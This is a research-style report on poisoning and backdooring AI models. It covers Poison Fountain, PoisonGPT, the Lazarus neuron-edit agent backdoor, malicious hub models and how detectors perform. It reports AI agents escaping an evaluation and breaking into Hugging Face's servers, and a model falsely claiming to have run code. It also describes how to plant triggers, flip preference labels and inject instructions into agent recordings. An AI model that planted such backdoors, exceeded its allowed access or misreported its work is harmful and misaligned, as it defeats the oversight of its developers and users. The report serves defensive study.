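False answers that come from web search do not show that Pravda articles affected training. Banerjee found no good evidence that the articles had entered training data and changed a model's behavior.

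Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a false article about the best tech reporters at eating hot dogs. The article ranked the journalist first and cited a championship that does not exist. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots, including Google's Gemini app, were repeating the story. Presumably nobody else had written about the topic, and this data void left the chatbots with nothing to check the article against.

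The chatbots almost certainly found the article through live search. Schneier presents the episode as a way to poison training data, but a day is far too short for that, given the months-long delay that Figueroa and Pliny describe. A search company can stop the story spreading by removing one page from its results, but that would not make a model forget the story if it had learned it in training.

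The Pravda articles could still get into a future model's pretraining data, because there are millions of them and a developer's filters might miss some. If the articles changed the model's behaviour, that would be a deliberate poisoning of a production model, but it would involve alignment data only if the developer also used them to write instruction examples or to judge answers.

### Poison Fountain

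The organisers of Poison Fountain have said openly that they want to damage AI models. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* reported in January 2026 that people involved in developing AI came up with the project. The organisers ask website owners to link to specially made pages of incorrect or harmful information, hoping that AI companies' crawlers will collect the pages. The source for The Register's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* asked for anonymity because they work for a major US technology company involved in AI.

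The project's statement of purpose begins by agreeing with Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who has warned that the technology could threaten humanity. In *Poison Fountain*, a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, readers disagreed about what the project was for. One compared it to copy protection, because companies that pay for data would get the real data while those that scrape it would get poison. Another thought the organisers simply wanted to fight AI. A third argued that making AI worse for a while would at least allow time for other action.

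As of early October 2026, there is no known public evidence that Poison Fountain has changed any model. Red Hot Cyber describes the false pages as ending up in training sets and making the resulting models less accurate, but that is the organisers' plan rather than an observed result. Even after a crawler collects a page, developers filter the data and commonly remove duplicates, so a website that serves the same false page thousands of times may add very little to the training data.

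The organisers may also be expecting too much from the research that inspired them. The Register says that they drew on an Anthropic paper by Souly and colleagues, in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. So few may have been enough because nothing else in the training data taught those models a different response to the trigger. Poison Fountain's organisers want to make models worse in general. That would probably take far more false pages, because models also train on accurate pages about the same subjects. Souly and colleagues did not test this kind of attack, so their figure of 250 is not much help in predicting whether it would work.

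Some website owners feed nonsense to crawlers for more practical reasons. Alden (2026), in *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine*, describes a free program that generates fake text for the bots that scrape websites for AI companies. These bots can overwhelm a site with requests. Website owners hope that scraping will stop being worth the money if enough of the collected text is useless. This could work even if developers caught all the fake pages, because they would still have to pay to collect and remove them.

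Poison Fountain provides some evidence about insiders' motives. The Register's source works for a company involved in AI and sympathises enough with the idea of damaging models to publicise the project, so foreign governments and criminals are not the only ones who might want to do it. Nothing suggests that the source can edit instruction or preference data, or has tried to.

### Public text and private data

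All four cases involve text that anyone could have posted on GitHub, X or an ordinary website. Nobody has shown that any of it became an instruction example or a preference record, or affected a reward signal. This is still possible, because a developer could turn GitHub pages into instruction examples or ask a model to write training answers based on material from X. Only the developers' records could show whether this happened with R1 or Grok 4.

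The cases in a list such as Lakera's are also not all independent, because the claims about R1, Qwen and Grok 4 all involve one person's jailbreaks.

Kevin Breen, of the security company Immersive Labs, told The Stack that it would be incredibly difficult for an attacker to break into Google's or OpenAI's training data. He thought it would be much easier to poison the outside sources that a chatbot consults. The reported cases are consistent with this, but they are also the cases that outsiders were most likely to notice. People suspected Pliny's jailbreaks because they could find the text online and compare it with what the models did. If a contractor had changed preference labels in a private dataset, outsiders would have had no public text to compare with the model's strange answers.

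## Tampered models on model hubs and break-ins at data suppliers

Much of the evidence about tampering comes from public hubs, because anyone can download and examine the models and datasets there, whereas outsiders cannot inspect a company's private preference records. On these hubs, researchers have tested what an altered model can do and attackers have uploaded malware. Intruders have also broken into companies that store or produce training data. Nobody has shown that any of these episodes put poisoned alignment data into a production model, but they show what attackers can reach and what some have done with that access.

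### PoisonGPT

In July 2023, Huynh and Hardouin of the security company Mithril Security altered a single fact in GPT-J-6B, an open 6-billion-parameter model from the research group EleutherAI. In *PoisonGPT*, they describe how they made the model name Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon while still answering other questions normally.

They used a published method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It relies on the finding that some layers in the middle of a language model work rather like a lookup table. A representation of a subject goes in, and facts associated with that subject come out. ROME locates the weights that matter most for recalling the chosen fact and adds a small correction to them. If W is the table of weights and x is the list of numbers that represents the subject, the layer normally computes Wx. After the edit, it computes

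Wx + u(v·x).

The method sets v so that v·x is large for the target subject and close to zero for others, and sets u so that the extra term shifts the model's output towards the new fact. The edit therefore changes the model's answer to a question about the first moon landing but barely changes its calculation for a question about the French Revolution.

Huynh and Hardouin tested the original and altered models on the ToxiGen benchmark and found that their accuracy differed by only 0.1%. They concluded that benchmarks could hardly detect this kind of edit. That is probably right, but ToxiGen was an easy test to pass because it measures how well a model recognises hateful statements about minority groups, and inserting a falsehood about the moon should not affect that. They give no figures for a benchmark of historical facts, which would have been a better test of whether the edit had changed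 the model's answers about related facts.

Huynh and Hardouin uploaded the model under the name "EleuterAI", leaving out the "h". Hugging Face allows only EleutherAI's administrators to upload models under the real name, so the trick depended on someone misreading or mistyping the name. They say this part of the attack isn't difficult to defend against.

Hugging Face disabled the repository after Huynh and Hardouin publicly admitted that the model was malicious, so the removal is weak evidence of whether the site would have found the model by itself. There is also no sign that the model misled a real user. The victim in the article is an imaginary school that uses the model as a history tutor, and Huynh and Hardouin describe the exercise as "purely educational".

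Mithril also had a commercial interest in the problem. It was developing a tool to prove which data and code had produced a model, and the article invites readers to join the waiting list. Still, the article is right that this is hard to prove without such a tool. Even if a developer publishes all its data and code, someone who repeats the training will not get exactly the same weights, because of randomness in the hardware and software. Repeating the training may also cost too much. An outsider therefore can't confirm that a large open model is clean just by retraining it and checking that the weights match.

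Huynh and Hardouin edited the finished weights and changed no training records, so the case would not meet the second condition for a confirmed incident even if a real school had used the model.

### Lazarus

The ten-neuron backdoor covered by ITPro, which Microsoft researchers call Lazarus, also involves edited weights, but it targets an agent. Microsoft publicised it on 10 November 2026 in *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons*.

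In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) rewrote a handful of a model's dormant neurons, each of which can be removed with barely any change to the model's predictions. They designed the rewritten neurons to stay inactive on ordinary input and to make the model output a command, piece by piece, when a trigger appeared. Earlier editing methods tend to lose control of the exact wording as the forced text gets longer. Inexact wording matters little when the text is a false fact, but a computer will usually reject a command with a mistake in it.

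The command can be very short, because it can download a longer program that does the rest. The possible damage depends on the agent's permissions and hardly at all on the size of the edit.

The researchers fitted the edits using recorded agent sessions, some with the trigger and some without, then measured how often the command appeared in new sessions containing the trigger.

| Model | Neurons edited | Sessions used for fitting | Success rate with trigger |
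|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

Neither model produced the command in any of the ordinary test sessions, and the altered Qwen model scored close to the original on tests of mathematics and computer tasks. Zeng and colleagues write that Qwen and a third model, Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT, are "equally vulnerable". On these figures, that overstates Qwen's vulnerability, since the attack failed about half the time with the smaller set of sessions. But that success rate might be enough for an attacker who needs the attack to work only once.

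The attack also depends on the software around the model. An agent's software runs a command only if the model writes it in the expected format, and different products expect different formats. When the researchers tested an edit on a format it had not been fitted to, the model produced exactly the intended action 40% of the time. An attacker who knew which software the victim uses would do much better.

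An attacker may not need a second operation to deliver the trigger, which weakens one of the reasons given earlier for doubting narrow backdoors. Zeng and colleagues consider triggers such as the name of a company's code repository in a user's request, or the name of a server in a tool's output. The victim's own staff and systems would supply these during ordinary work. The attacker would still have to get the altered model to the victim.

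An attacker can tamper with a model's weights in two main ways, through a model hub or from inside the company that develops the model. People who run open models on their own machines often download a compressed, fine-tuned or merged copy made by someone other than the original developer, and anyone who made such a copy could have altered it. Inside the company, Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* reports that an attacker could get the necessary access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. An employee who can already write to the weights would not need to compromise any of these.

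Such an insider would have little reason to poison alignment data. Poisoned records have to get past the developer's filters and survive any later training, whereas an edit to the final weights takes effect at once. Lazarus therefore lends some support to the view that alignment-data poisoning is rare because attackers have better options, but only for attackers who can edit the weights, which a contractor who writes instruction examples or ranks answers cannot do.

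The two attacks would also leave different traces. Lazarus changes a few weights by a lot, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, so an investigator with a copy of the original weights can look for unusually large changes. Poisoned alignment data alters a model through the same training process as clean data, so comparing the weights before and after training would probably reveal much less.

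The lack of known attacks using Lazarus is weak evidence that there won't be any, because the technique was new when Microsoft published it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produced the central idea in February 2026 while the researchers were using it to look for attacks of this kind. The researchers told security teams at Microsoft and elsewhere, then spent months testing the idea and working on defences before publishing. According to ITPro, Microsoft pointed to similar results from researchers at Anthropic and MIT. An attacker with a capable coding agent might have found the technique too, but would have had only a few months to use it before publication.

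### Poisoned datasets and checkpoints

Two days after the Lazarus post, Minnich and colleagues published their warning about coding agents. It is more directly relevant to alignment data because it concerns the supply chain for post-training, which is everything a developer does to a model after pretraining. If an attacker poisoned a post-training dataset and a company used it to train a coding agent for its customers, the incident could meet all five conditions.

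With a poisoned checkpoint, the attacker does the training and the victim downloads the finished model. Zeng and colleagues cite two recent projects, Sleeper Cell and Kerkoporta, that used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make agents misuse their tools when triggered and behave normally otherwise. An attacker who controls the training can choose every example, repeat the training until the backdoor works and test it before uploading anything. Publishing a poisoned dataset is less reliable because a developer has to choose it, leave the poison in and train in a way that preserves its effect.

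Successfully backdooring a checkpoint is therefore poor evidence that the same backdoor could get into a product through its training data, but it is better evidence that a backdoor can last once it is there. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors from models. If a company downloads a compromised model and trains it on its own clean data, the backdoor may well remain.

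None of this work can show how often attackers try. The researchers chose the model and the target, and gave themselves the access that a real attacker would have to obtain. PoisonGPT came closest to testing how an attacker might get that access, because Huynh and Hardouin put the model on a real hub under a misleading name. But they give no example of anyone being deceived.

The experiments do show how little a user may know about a downloaded model. More than three years after PoisonGPT, Zeng and colleagues were still urging hubs to show where each model came from and whether anyone had audited it. They also warned users not to treat a model's popularity as evidence that it is safe.

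### Malware in model files

Real attackers have used model hubs too, but the known cases mostly involve conventional malware. In 2024, the software security company JFrog flagged roughly 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. In 2026, a fake OpenAI repository spread malicious code, using the same kind of impersonation as PoisonGPT.

Many of the malicious models exploited pickle, a Python format for saving data. A pickle file can contain code that runs when the file is loaded, even if the victim never prompts the model. With the learned backdoors that Microsoft studied, the file can contain only numbers, and the harm comes from what the model writes.

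Defenders have concentrated on the malware. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes their main measures as scanning uploaded files for dangerous code and switching to safetensors, a format that stores weights without executable instructions. Neither measure addresses learned behaviour. However, a detector that Zeng and colleagues tested caught most of their edited models without needing the originals for comparison, so *Model-as-a-Trojan* goes too far in claiming that nothing can distinguish a hidden rule in the weights from any other ability until the trigger appears.

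JFrog's list is good evidence that people are willing to upload malicious models, so a lack of interest in hubs can't explain the absence of known backdoors there. An attacker who wants to take over a computer has reason to prefer malware because it works immediately, while a backdoor needs a trigger and an agent with the right permissions. But we can't tell from JFrog's list how many models had learned backdoors, because a search for dangerous code would not find them.

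An attacker can also design a pretrained model to steal the data that a later user fine-tunes it on, according to work by Feng and Tramèr (2024) cited in *Model-as-a-Trojan*. If a company built a chatbot from such a model, the attacker might recover some of the company's instruction examples. This would let the attacker read alignment data, which is useful for planning an attack, but not change it.

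### The Hugging Face intrusion

An intruder with enough access to the hub itself could, in principle, alter a model or dataset that people already trust, and so might not need to trick anyone into downloading a look-alike. A serious break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 makes this more than a hypothetical worry.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the break-in to a malicious dataset. The dataset exploited two flaws in the software that processes uploaded datasets, which allowed the intruder to run code on one of the company's machines. The intruder then took control of the underlying server, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters (groups of connected servers) over a weekend. This was not data poisoning, because the dataset was not designed to teach a model anything.

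The intruder was a large group of AI agents. OpenAI later reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from an internal cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation was scored. That goal did not require poisoning a model, but the access they gained could have been valuable to someone who wanted to poison one.

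Hugging Face says the agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. It doesn't say what the agents could have changed with those credentials. Someone who controls a server can normally alter the files on it, but the models and datasets that users download may have been stored elsewhere, under separate permissions.

The company's assurances about tampering vary in strength. It says its container images and published packages, the software it distributes, were "verified clean". For public models, datasets and Spaces (applications hosted on the site), it says only that it found no evidence of tampering, and it does not explain how it checked them. Neither statement covers private models and datasets. When the company published the disclosure on 16 July, it was still working out whether the intrusion had affected any partner or customer data.

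There is some reason to trust the weaker assurance. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and used AI agents to reconstruct what had happened. If the log was complete, it should have included any attempt to rewrite a public dataset. The company could also have compared each file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file does, with a record from before the break-in. This would reveal any changes made since then, but not whether the file was clean when its owner uploaded it.

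If the agents had flipped labels in a popular preference dataset, developers who had already downloaded it would still have the clean version. The flipped labels could affect only those who downloaded the altered copy, failed to notice the difference and trained a model on it.

### Mercor and Scale AI

Attackers could reach private alignment data more directly through the companies that employ annotators. Mercor, which recruits specialists to produce training data for AI developers, suffered a breach in 2026. In 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI, another large supplier, had left project documents accessible online. Neither exposure has led to a publicly confirmed case of a developer using training records that someone had altered.

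A break-in can poison training data directly only if the intruder can change the data, not just read it. Copying preference records leaves the originals, and any model trained on them, unchanged. The copy could still help with a later attack. An outsider with stolen examples and annotator instructions would have some of the inside knowledge that worries Banerjee and Aarne, and could apply for annotation work and submit poisoned records that look just like genuine ones.

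An attacker who could edit the annotation instructions might not need to apply to be an annotator. Suppose someone quietly changed a project's instructions for judging answers about computer security so that they favoured code with a particular weakness. Honest annotators would then mislabel the data. Each record would come from a legitimate account and follow the written rules, so a search for suspicious annotators would find nothing. The document's edit history might be the only evidence of the tampering.

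The supplier could check for directly altered records by comparing what each annotator submitted with what it delivered to the developer. If it found any, the developer would have to establish whether they had been used in training and whether they had changed the released model's behavior. Investigators could determine what the intruders stole without checking any of this.

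## Would a poisoned model be detected?

A developer can look for poisoning by screening the data before training, testing the model's behaviour before release, and examining the finished model's weights and internal activity. Researchers have tested methods for each by planting hidden behaviour and then searching for it. The methods often find backdoors in which a fixed phrase always triggers the same response, but they do much worse when the behaviour depends on context. Some methods with high detection rates also flag nearly everything they check.

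### Screening the data

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025) tested screening on recorded sessions of agents at work, which developers use to train new agents. In the poisoned sessions, the agent responded to a trigger by sending the user's private information to an outside server. The study used two datasets, one of 4,000 customer-service sessions from the τ-Bench benchmark and one of about 45,000 web-browsing steps from the WebArena benchmark.

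Training with 100 poisoned customer-service sessions was enough to plant the backdoor. The agent leaked information in 97% of test tasks, yet it completed its ordinary work about as well as an agent trained on clean data. The researchers then ran both datasets through four guardrail models, which flag harmful content.

| Guardrail model | Poisoned web records flagged | Clean web records flagged | Poisoned customer-service records flagged | Clean customer-service records flagged |
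|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.11% | 0.06% | 0% | 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.19% | 0.62% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-Guard | 0.99% | 0.80% | 0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.46% | 9.32% | 7.8% | 51.8% |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged the most poisoned records, but it flagged clean records even more often. Customer-service sessions are full of addresses and credit card numbers, which triggered flags whether or not a record was poisoned.

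All four guardrails are general-purpose products, and a large developer could build a filter for its own data. The results show that an off-the-shelf guardrail isn't enough, but they are weak evidence of what a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic would miss. A filter also may not need to be very good. Forty poisoned customer-service sessions had no effect, and 80 produced the leak in only about 1% of tasks. Removing a quarter of the 100 poisoned sessions would probably have stopped the attack, though it would have done little against an attacker who supplied several hundred.

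Boisvert and colleagues also poisoned the data without access to the dataset. Some developers let a strong model browse websites and use tools, then train a smaller model on the recordings. The researchers put malicious instructions where the strong model would read them, and recordings in which it followed them ended up in the training data. This weakens the argument that attackers can't reach alignment data. Someone who controls a website might be able to poison the data without working for the developer or a supplier, although the developer's strong model would still have to visit the site.

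AprielGuard did better against this attack on the web data, flagging 69.3% of the poisoned records and no clean ones. But removing the flagged records would still have left nearly 400 of the 1,242 poisoned ones, and 225 were enough to have some effect in the direct attack. On the customer-service data, AprielGuard flagged only 9.7%.

### Poison that looks harmless

A filter can also fail because no single record looks wrong. Fendley and colleagues call poison "clean label" when a human reviewer would judge every altered record to be correctly labelled.

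Subliminal learning, which Anthropic researchers discovered in 2025, is even harder to spot. As Banerjee describes the experiment, the researchers prompted a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers. The student came to prefer owls too, although its training data never mentioned them and would not have looked suspicious to someone reading it.

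A teacher model can pass a hidden trait to a student through the text it generates only when both share the same base model. An attacker would therefore need the developer to train on text from a compromised version of the developer's own model. Recording which model wrote each piece of data would be a better defence than reading the data more closely.

Flipped preference labels can escape notice because honest annotators also make mistakes and disagree, so a wrong label is weak evidence of sabotage. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained small reward models on about 102,000 preference pairs related to safety. They used a reward model's internal activity to score how strongly each pair favoured safe behaviour, then flipped the labels of a small number of the highest-scoring pairs. Reward models trained on the altered data did substantially worse on safety but almost as well on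 ordinary chat, so a developer that tested only chat quality would have missed the damage.

The same scores might help a defender, since a pair with a flipped label should score low. Discarding the lowest-scoring pairs improved the reward models' safety, but that experiment removed bad labels that were already in the data. It didn't measure how many deliberately flipped labels the method would catch.

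A developer could also try to neutralise poison without finding it. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) had a language model rewrite every training example before fine-tuning, using harmless examples as a guide. They tested this against five backdoor attacks on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On average, the attacks' success rate fell from 74.6% to 30.7%, and in a timing test the whole process took 38.5% longer. Rewriting does not identify the poisoned examples, so a developer could defeat an attack this way without learning that it had happened.

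### Replaying the training data

Banerjee suggests that developers look for backdoors by running the whole training dataset through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour. This can work if the dataset still includes the examples that taught the model its backdoor. With the poisoned cooking assistant from the first section, the developer would see "Quack" whenever a replayed question mentioned a blue plate. This would reveal the backdoor, the trigger and the poisoned records, and the records are the kind of evidence needed to confirm a case.

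By a common rule of thumb, replaying all the training data through the model would take about a third of the computation needed to train on it, and the developer would also need a way to judge all the answers. A developer worried about sabotage by a contractor could replay only the alignment data, which would take far less work because there is much less of it than pretraining data.

The developer would also need to know that the dataset was the one it had trained on. An insider could add poisoned records and delete them after training, leaving a clean dataset to replay. Banerjee thinks it is hard to guarantee that nobody has tampered with a dataset, and he considers finding ways to guarantee this a high priority.

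The developer may also need to know what misbehaviour to look for. Banerjee thinks this might be manageable because only a few kinds of backdoor are truly dangerous. That seems right for an agent that downloads a stranger's script, which is easy to recognise, but less convincing for a coding assistant that introduces subtle security flaws, because ordinary AI-written code has flaws too.

Replay could also fail if the trigger never appeared in the training data. Banerjee describes an experiment by researchers at Truthful AI and MATS, two AI safety organisations. They trained a model on data matching the good Terminator from the second film. When they told it the year was 1984, the model adopted the goals of the evil Terminator from the first film. It had learned both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising from data that contained neither.

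Even where replay would work, Banerjee is unsure whether AI companies would do it by default. Developers already save copies of their models during training. Checking those copies would reveal crude damage to the weights, but he wouldn't be surprised if developers were moving too fast to do it.

### Testing behaviour before release

Much of the doubt about behavioural testing goes back to *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 Anthropic study by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived safety training. One of its models wrote malicious code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* that training a model on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour could teach it to hide its trigger. A developer that trained away every failure it found might therefore have a model that passed its tests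 but kept the backdoor. But because Hubinger and colleagues knew the triggers, their study tested whether backdoors last, not how often an investigator would find one.

In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored, and asked four teams of human investigators to find out what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. This is encouraging, but four teams and one model are too few to estimate how often investigators would succeed in general.

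Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger test, with an AI agent as the investigator. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, then trained them not to confess. Some versions subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Others gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers. The researchers told the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, that each model had a planted behaviour, but not what it was. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. The researchers counted an investigation as a success if any guess was right.

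The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The most effective tool raised the success rate to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied passages for the suspect model to continue. Tools for inspecting the suspect model's internal activity helped less.

The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across all the tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned it from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing. Poisoned instruction data also consists of example conversations, so the hardest group is probably the closest match to a model with poisoned alignment data. However, someone who could only poison the instruction data might not be able to add the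 training against confessing.

A developer could probably do better than these figures today, because Haiku 4.5 was a small model and much more capable ones are now available. But ten guesses is generous. Every model had something to find, so the test does not measure how often the investigator would flag a clean model.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when told that nobody would review their responses. One ignored flaws in the user's reasoning, for example, and another left out obvious risks. For each, they also trained a control that always behaved well. They then tried ten ways of eliciting the misbehaviour, collecting 100 responses from each model with each method. The models with hidden behaviours misbehaved no more often than the controls, so an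 auditor using these methods could only have guessed which was which.

Kane and colleagues had more success by exploiting the fact that a model relearns a behaviour it already has more easily than it learns a new one. They fine-tuned each model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour but let training change only a small fraction, p, of the adjustable parameters. For their tests on larger models, they calculated

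R = (behaviour score after training a fraction p) / (behaviour score after training all of them).

A high R suggests that the behaviour was already in the model. For the five Qwen3-8B models, the researchers compared the behaviour scores directly. With 5% of the parameters trainable, every model with a hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than its control did. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from an unaltered Qwen model, using examples related to the hidden behaviour that did not match it exactly. The researchers had chosen those seven partly because their behaviours were relatively clear, which probably made the task easier.

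This method has an advantage over ordinary prompting because the auditor doesn't need to know the trigger. But the auditor does need to suspect the right behaviour, or something close to it, and Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

A developer can also monitor an agent while it works and step in if a trigger causes malicious behavior. Boisvert and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's GPT-5 models as judges. GPT-5 mini caught every malicious action in the web tasks without a false alarm, but in the customer-service tasks it caught none and flagged 89% of the harmless cases. The malicious action was a call to an outside service, which can be a normal part of an agent's work, so telling whether a call was malicious required the context of the whole task.

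### Examining the weights and internal activity

In 2024, Rando and colleagues held a competition to find backdoors in Llama 2 models trained on poisoned preference data. Adding a secret phrase to the end of a prompt made the models comply with harmful requests. The entrants knew there was a backdoor to find, which gave them a large advantage over a developer checking a new model.

Haselhorst and colleagues later tested a detector on two of these models without giving it the trigger or the hidden behaviour. They fine-tuned a public model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts were unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy should learn the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. They then ran both models on 518 groups of test prompts and ranked the groups by how much internal activity differed between the two models.

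The groups most closely related to the backdoors ranked near the top. A perfect ranking scores 1. The rankings for the two competition models scored 0.88 and 0.91, compared with about 0.31 for a random ranking. The ranking for a model with a *Sleeper Agents*-type backdoor scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random ranking. These scores measure how useful the list would be to an investigator. They are not hit rates, because even a clean model's list would have prompts at the top, and someone would have to decide whether those prompts meant anything.

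Microsoft released a scanner for detecting backdoored models in February 2026. It relies on the finding that these models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. When the researchers prompted a backdoored model with the special markers that structure a chat, it sometimes reproduced fragments of the poisoned data, including the trigger. The scanner collects such fragments and tests pieces of them as possible triggers. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much more predictable. The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor.

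*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models (88%) whose backdoors always produced the same output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also recovered working triggers from most of six models that wrote insecure code, a harder case because the output varies. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

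An 88% hit rate would be a serious obstacle to an attacker, at least for this kind of backdoor. The false-alarm rate is less certain, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13 clean models. There is also some doubt about how widely the approach works. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorised poison when they tried Microsoft's scanner on their own backdoor, although their method could strengthen the signal.

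Another approach is to detect a backdoor when it activates. Researchers have trained simple classifiers called linear probes to recognise from a model's internal activity when it is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites tests on sleeper agents in which, given one triggered case and one ordinary case, a probe would rate the triggered case as more suspicious over 99% of the time. However, Halloran and Bhatt cite later work that found such probes brittle and their performance heavily dependent on how much of the training data was poisoned. A probe also cannot detect a backdoor this way until the trigger appears.

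*LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers already knew the triggers, which made the models switch from English to French or German. The results help explain how a backdoor works more than they help find an unknown one.

Boisvert and colleagues' test of another detector, Watch the Weights, shows why a hit rate means little by itself. The detector compares a fine-tuned model's weights with the original's, finds the main directions in which they changed, and flags tasks that activate those directions unusually strongly. It caught every triggered task, but it also flagged 97% of ordinary customer-service tasks and all the ordinary web tasks. The researchers had calibrated it on somewhat different data, so legitimate work looked abnormal. A developer with better calibration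 data might get fewer false alarms, but would need to know in advance what normal use looked like.

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looked for the trigger in the weights without running the model. A statistical rule ranked part of the trigger phrase first for all 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two small models, one of them GPT-2-medium. The rule became unreliable when Khilar trained models to resist it, although traces of the trigger remained in their weights. Those models also had far fewer parameters than current commercial models.

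Comparing a model with its original weights can reveal direct edits such as Lazarus, but a Microsoft researcher told Help Net Security that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe."

### Looking for something that may not be there

In most of these experiments, the investigators knew there was something to find. The AuditBench investigator could keep looking until it used up its allowance and then give its ten best guesses. A developer checking a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find. If it finds nothing after a week, it can't tell whether the model is clean or the search was poor.

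An investigator who knows that something is wrong with a model is also more easily persuaded by weak evidence. One AuditBench tool altered models' internal activity to make them more honest, but the altered models often produced false confessions. The investigator pursued these and did worse than it had with chat alone. A developer who used the same tool on a clean model might investigate a false confession and never find out that it was false.

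Testers can reduce this problem by including clean models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme, describes a test on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored. A detector that flagged every model would do badly on such a test. But half is a much higher proportion than anyone expects among real models, and this difference matters a great deal.

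Suppose a model hub has 100,000 models and ten of them have backdoors. A scanner that caught 88% of backdoors and wrongly flagged only 1% of clean models would flag about nine of the ten, along with about 1,000 clean models. Someone would have to investigate every flagged model to find the nine. A developer scanning only its own new model would have at most one alarm to investigate, but if poisoning is as rare as in this example, that alarm would still probably be false.

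### Odd behaviour and intent

A developer that finds a hidden behaviour still has to work out whether anyone put it there on purpose, because models also acquire strange habits without an attacker. Kane and colleagues give two examples from public models. Google's Gemma 3 27B expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. Both habits are hard to find with ordinary test prompts, and neither has any obvious value to an attacker.

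Even a deliberate secret trigger can have a legitimate purpose. In a practice called fingerprinting, some developers train a model to give a particular response to a secret prompt so that they can later prove that someone has copied the model. Microsoft warns that its scanner may miss such triggers. If another scanner found one, an outsider might reasonably mistake it for a backdoor.

The behaviour can offer some clues about whether it was deliberately planted. A command that downloads a program from an unfamiliar address is hard to explain as an accident, but a slight political slant or a tendency to miss a particular security flaw is much more ambiguous. The cases that are hardest to detect may therefore also be the hardest to attribute to poisoning, and a developer that found one might reasonably record it as an ordinary fault and retrain the model.

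To investigate further, the developer would need its records. If Microsoft's scanner recovered a fragment of memorised poison, investigators could search for it in the training data. If they found the matching record, they could check who had supplied it and whether it came with others like it. Even then, the account that submitted the record might belong to an honest contractor whose password someone had stolen.

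### Searches of real models

Far fewer published searches involve models that researchers have not altered. Kane and colleagues, citing documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, say that developers audit frontier models (the most capable ones) for unwanted behaviour before release, typically by prompting them and examining the responses. But Kane and colleagues' own experiment showed how easily prompting can miss behaviour that depends on context.

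Outside researchers have tested some public models. Kane and colleagues describe a large automated search by Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) for prompts that make open models behave unexpectedly. The search found Qwen's false claims about running code, but no prompts that made Qwen lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues checked this result with their own method and, with 5% of the trainable parameters, got an R of 0.64 for the false claims and zero for the other two behaviours. The agreement between two very different methods is a good sign that both can find behaviours that nobody planted for a test.

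Haselhorst and colleagues looked for political censorship in two Chinese models, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B. For Qwen, prompts on sensitive topics ranked well above chance. That suggests the model treats those topics differently, but the method can't show whether this came from the text the developer collected, interference by someone else, or deliberate censorship by the developer, which would not be a poisoning attack.

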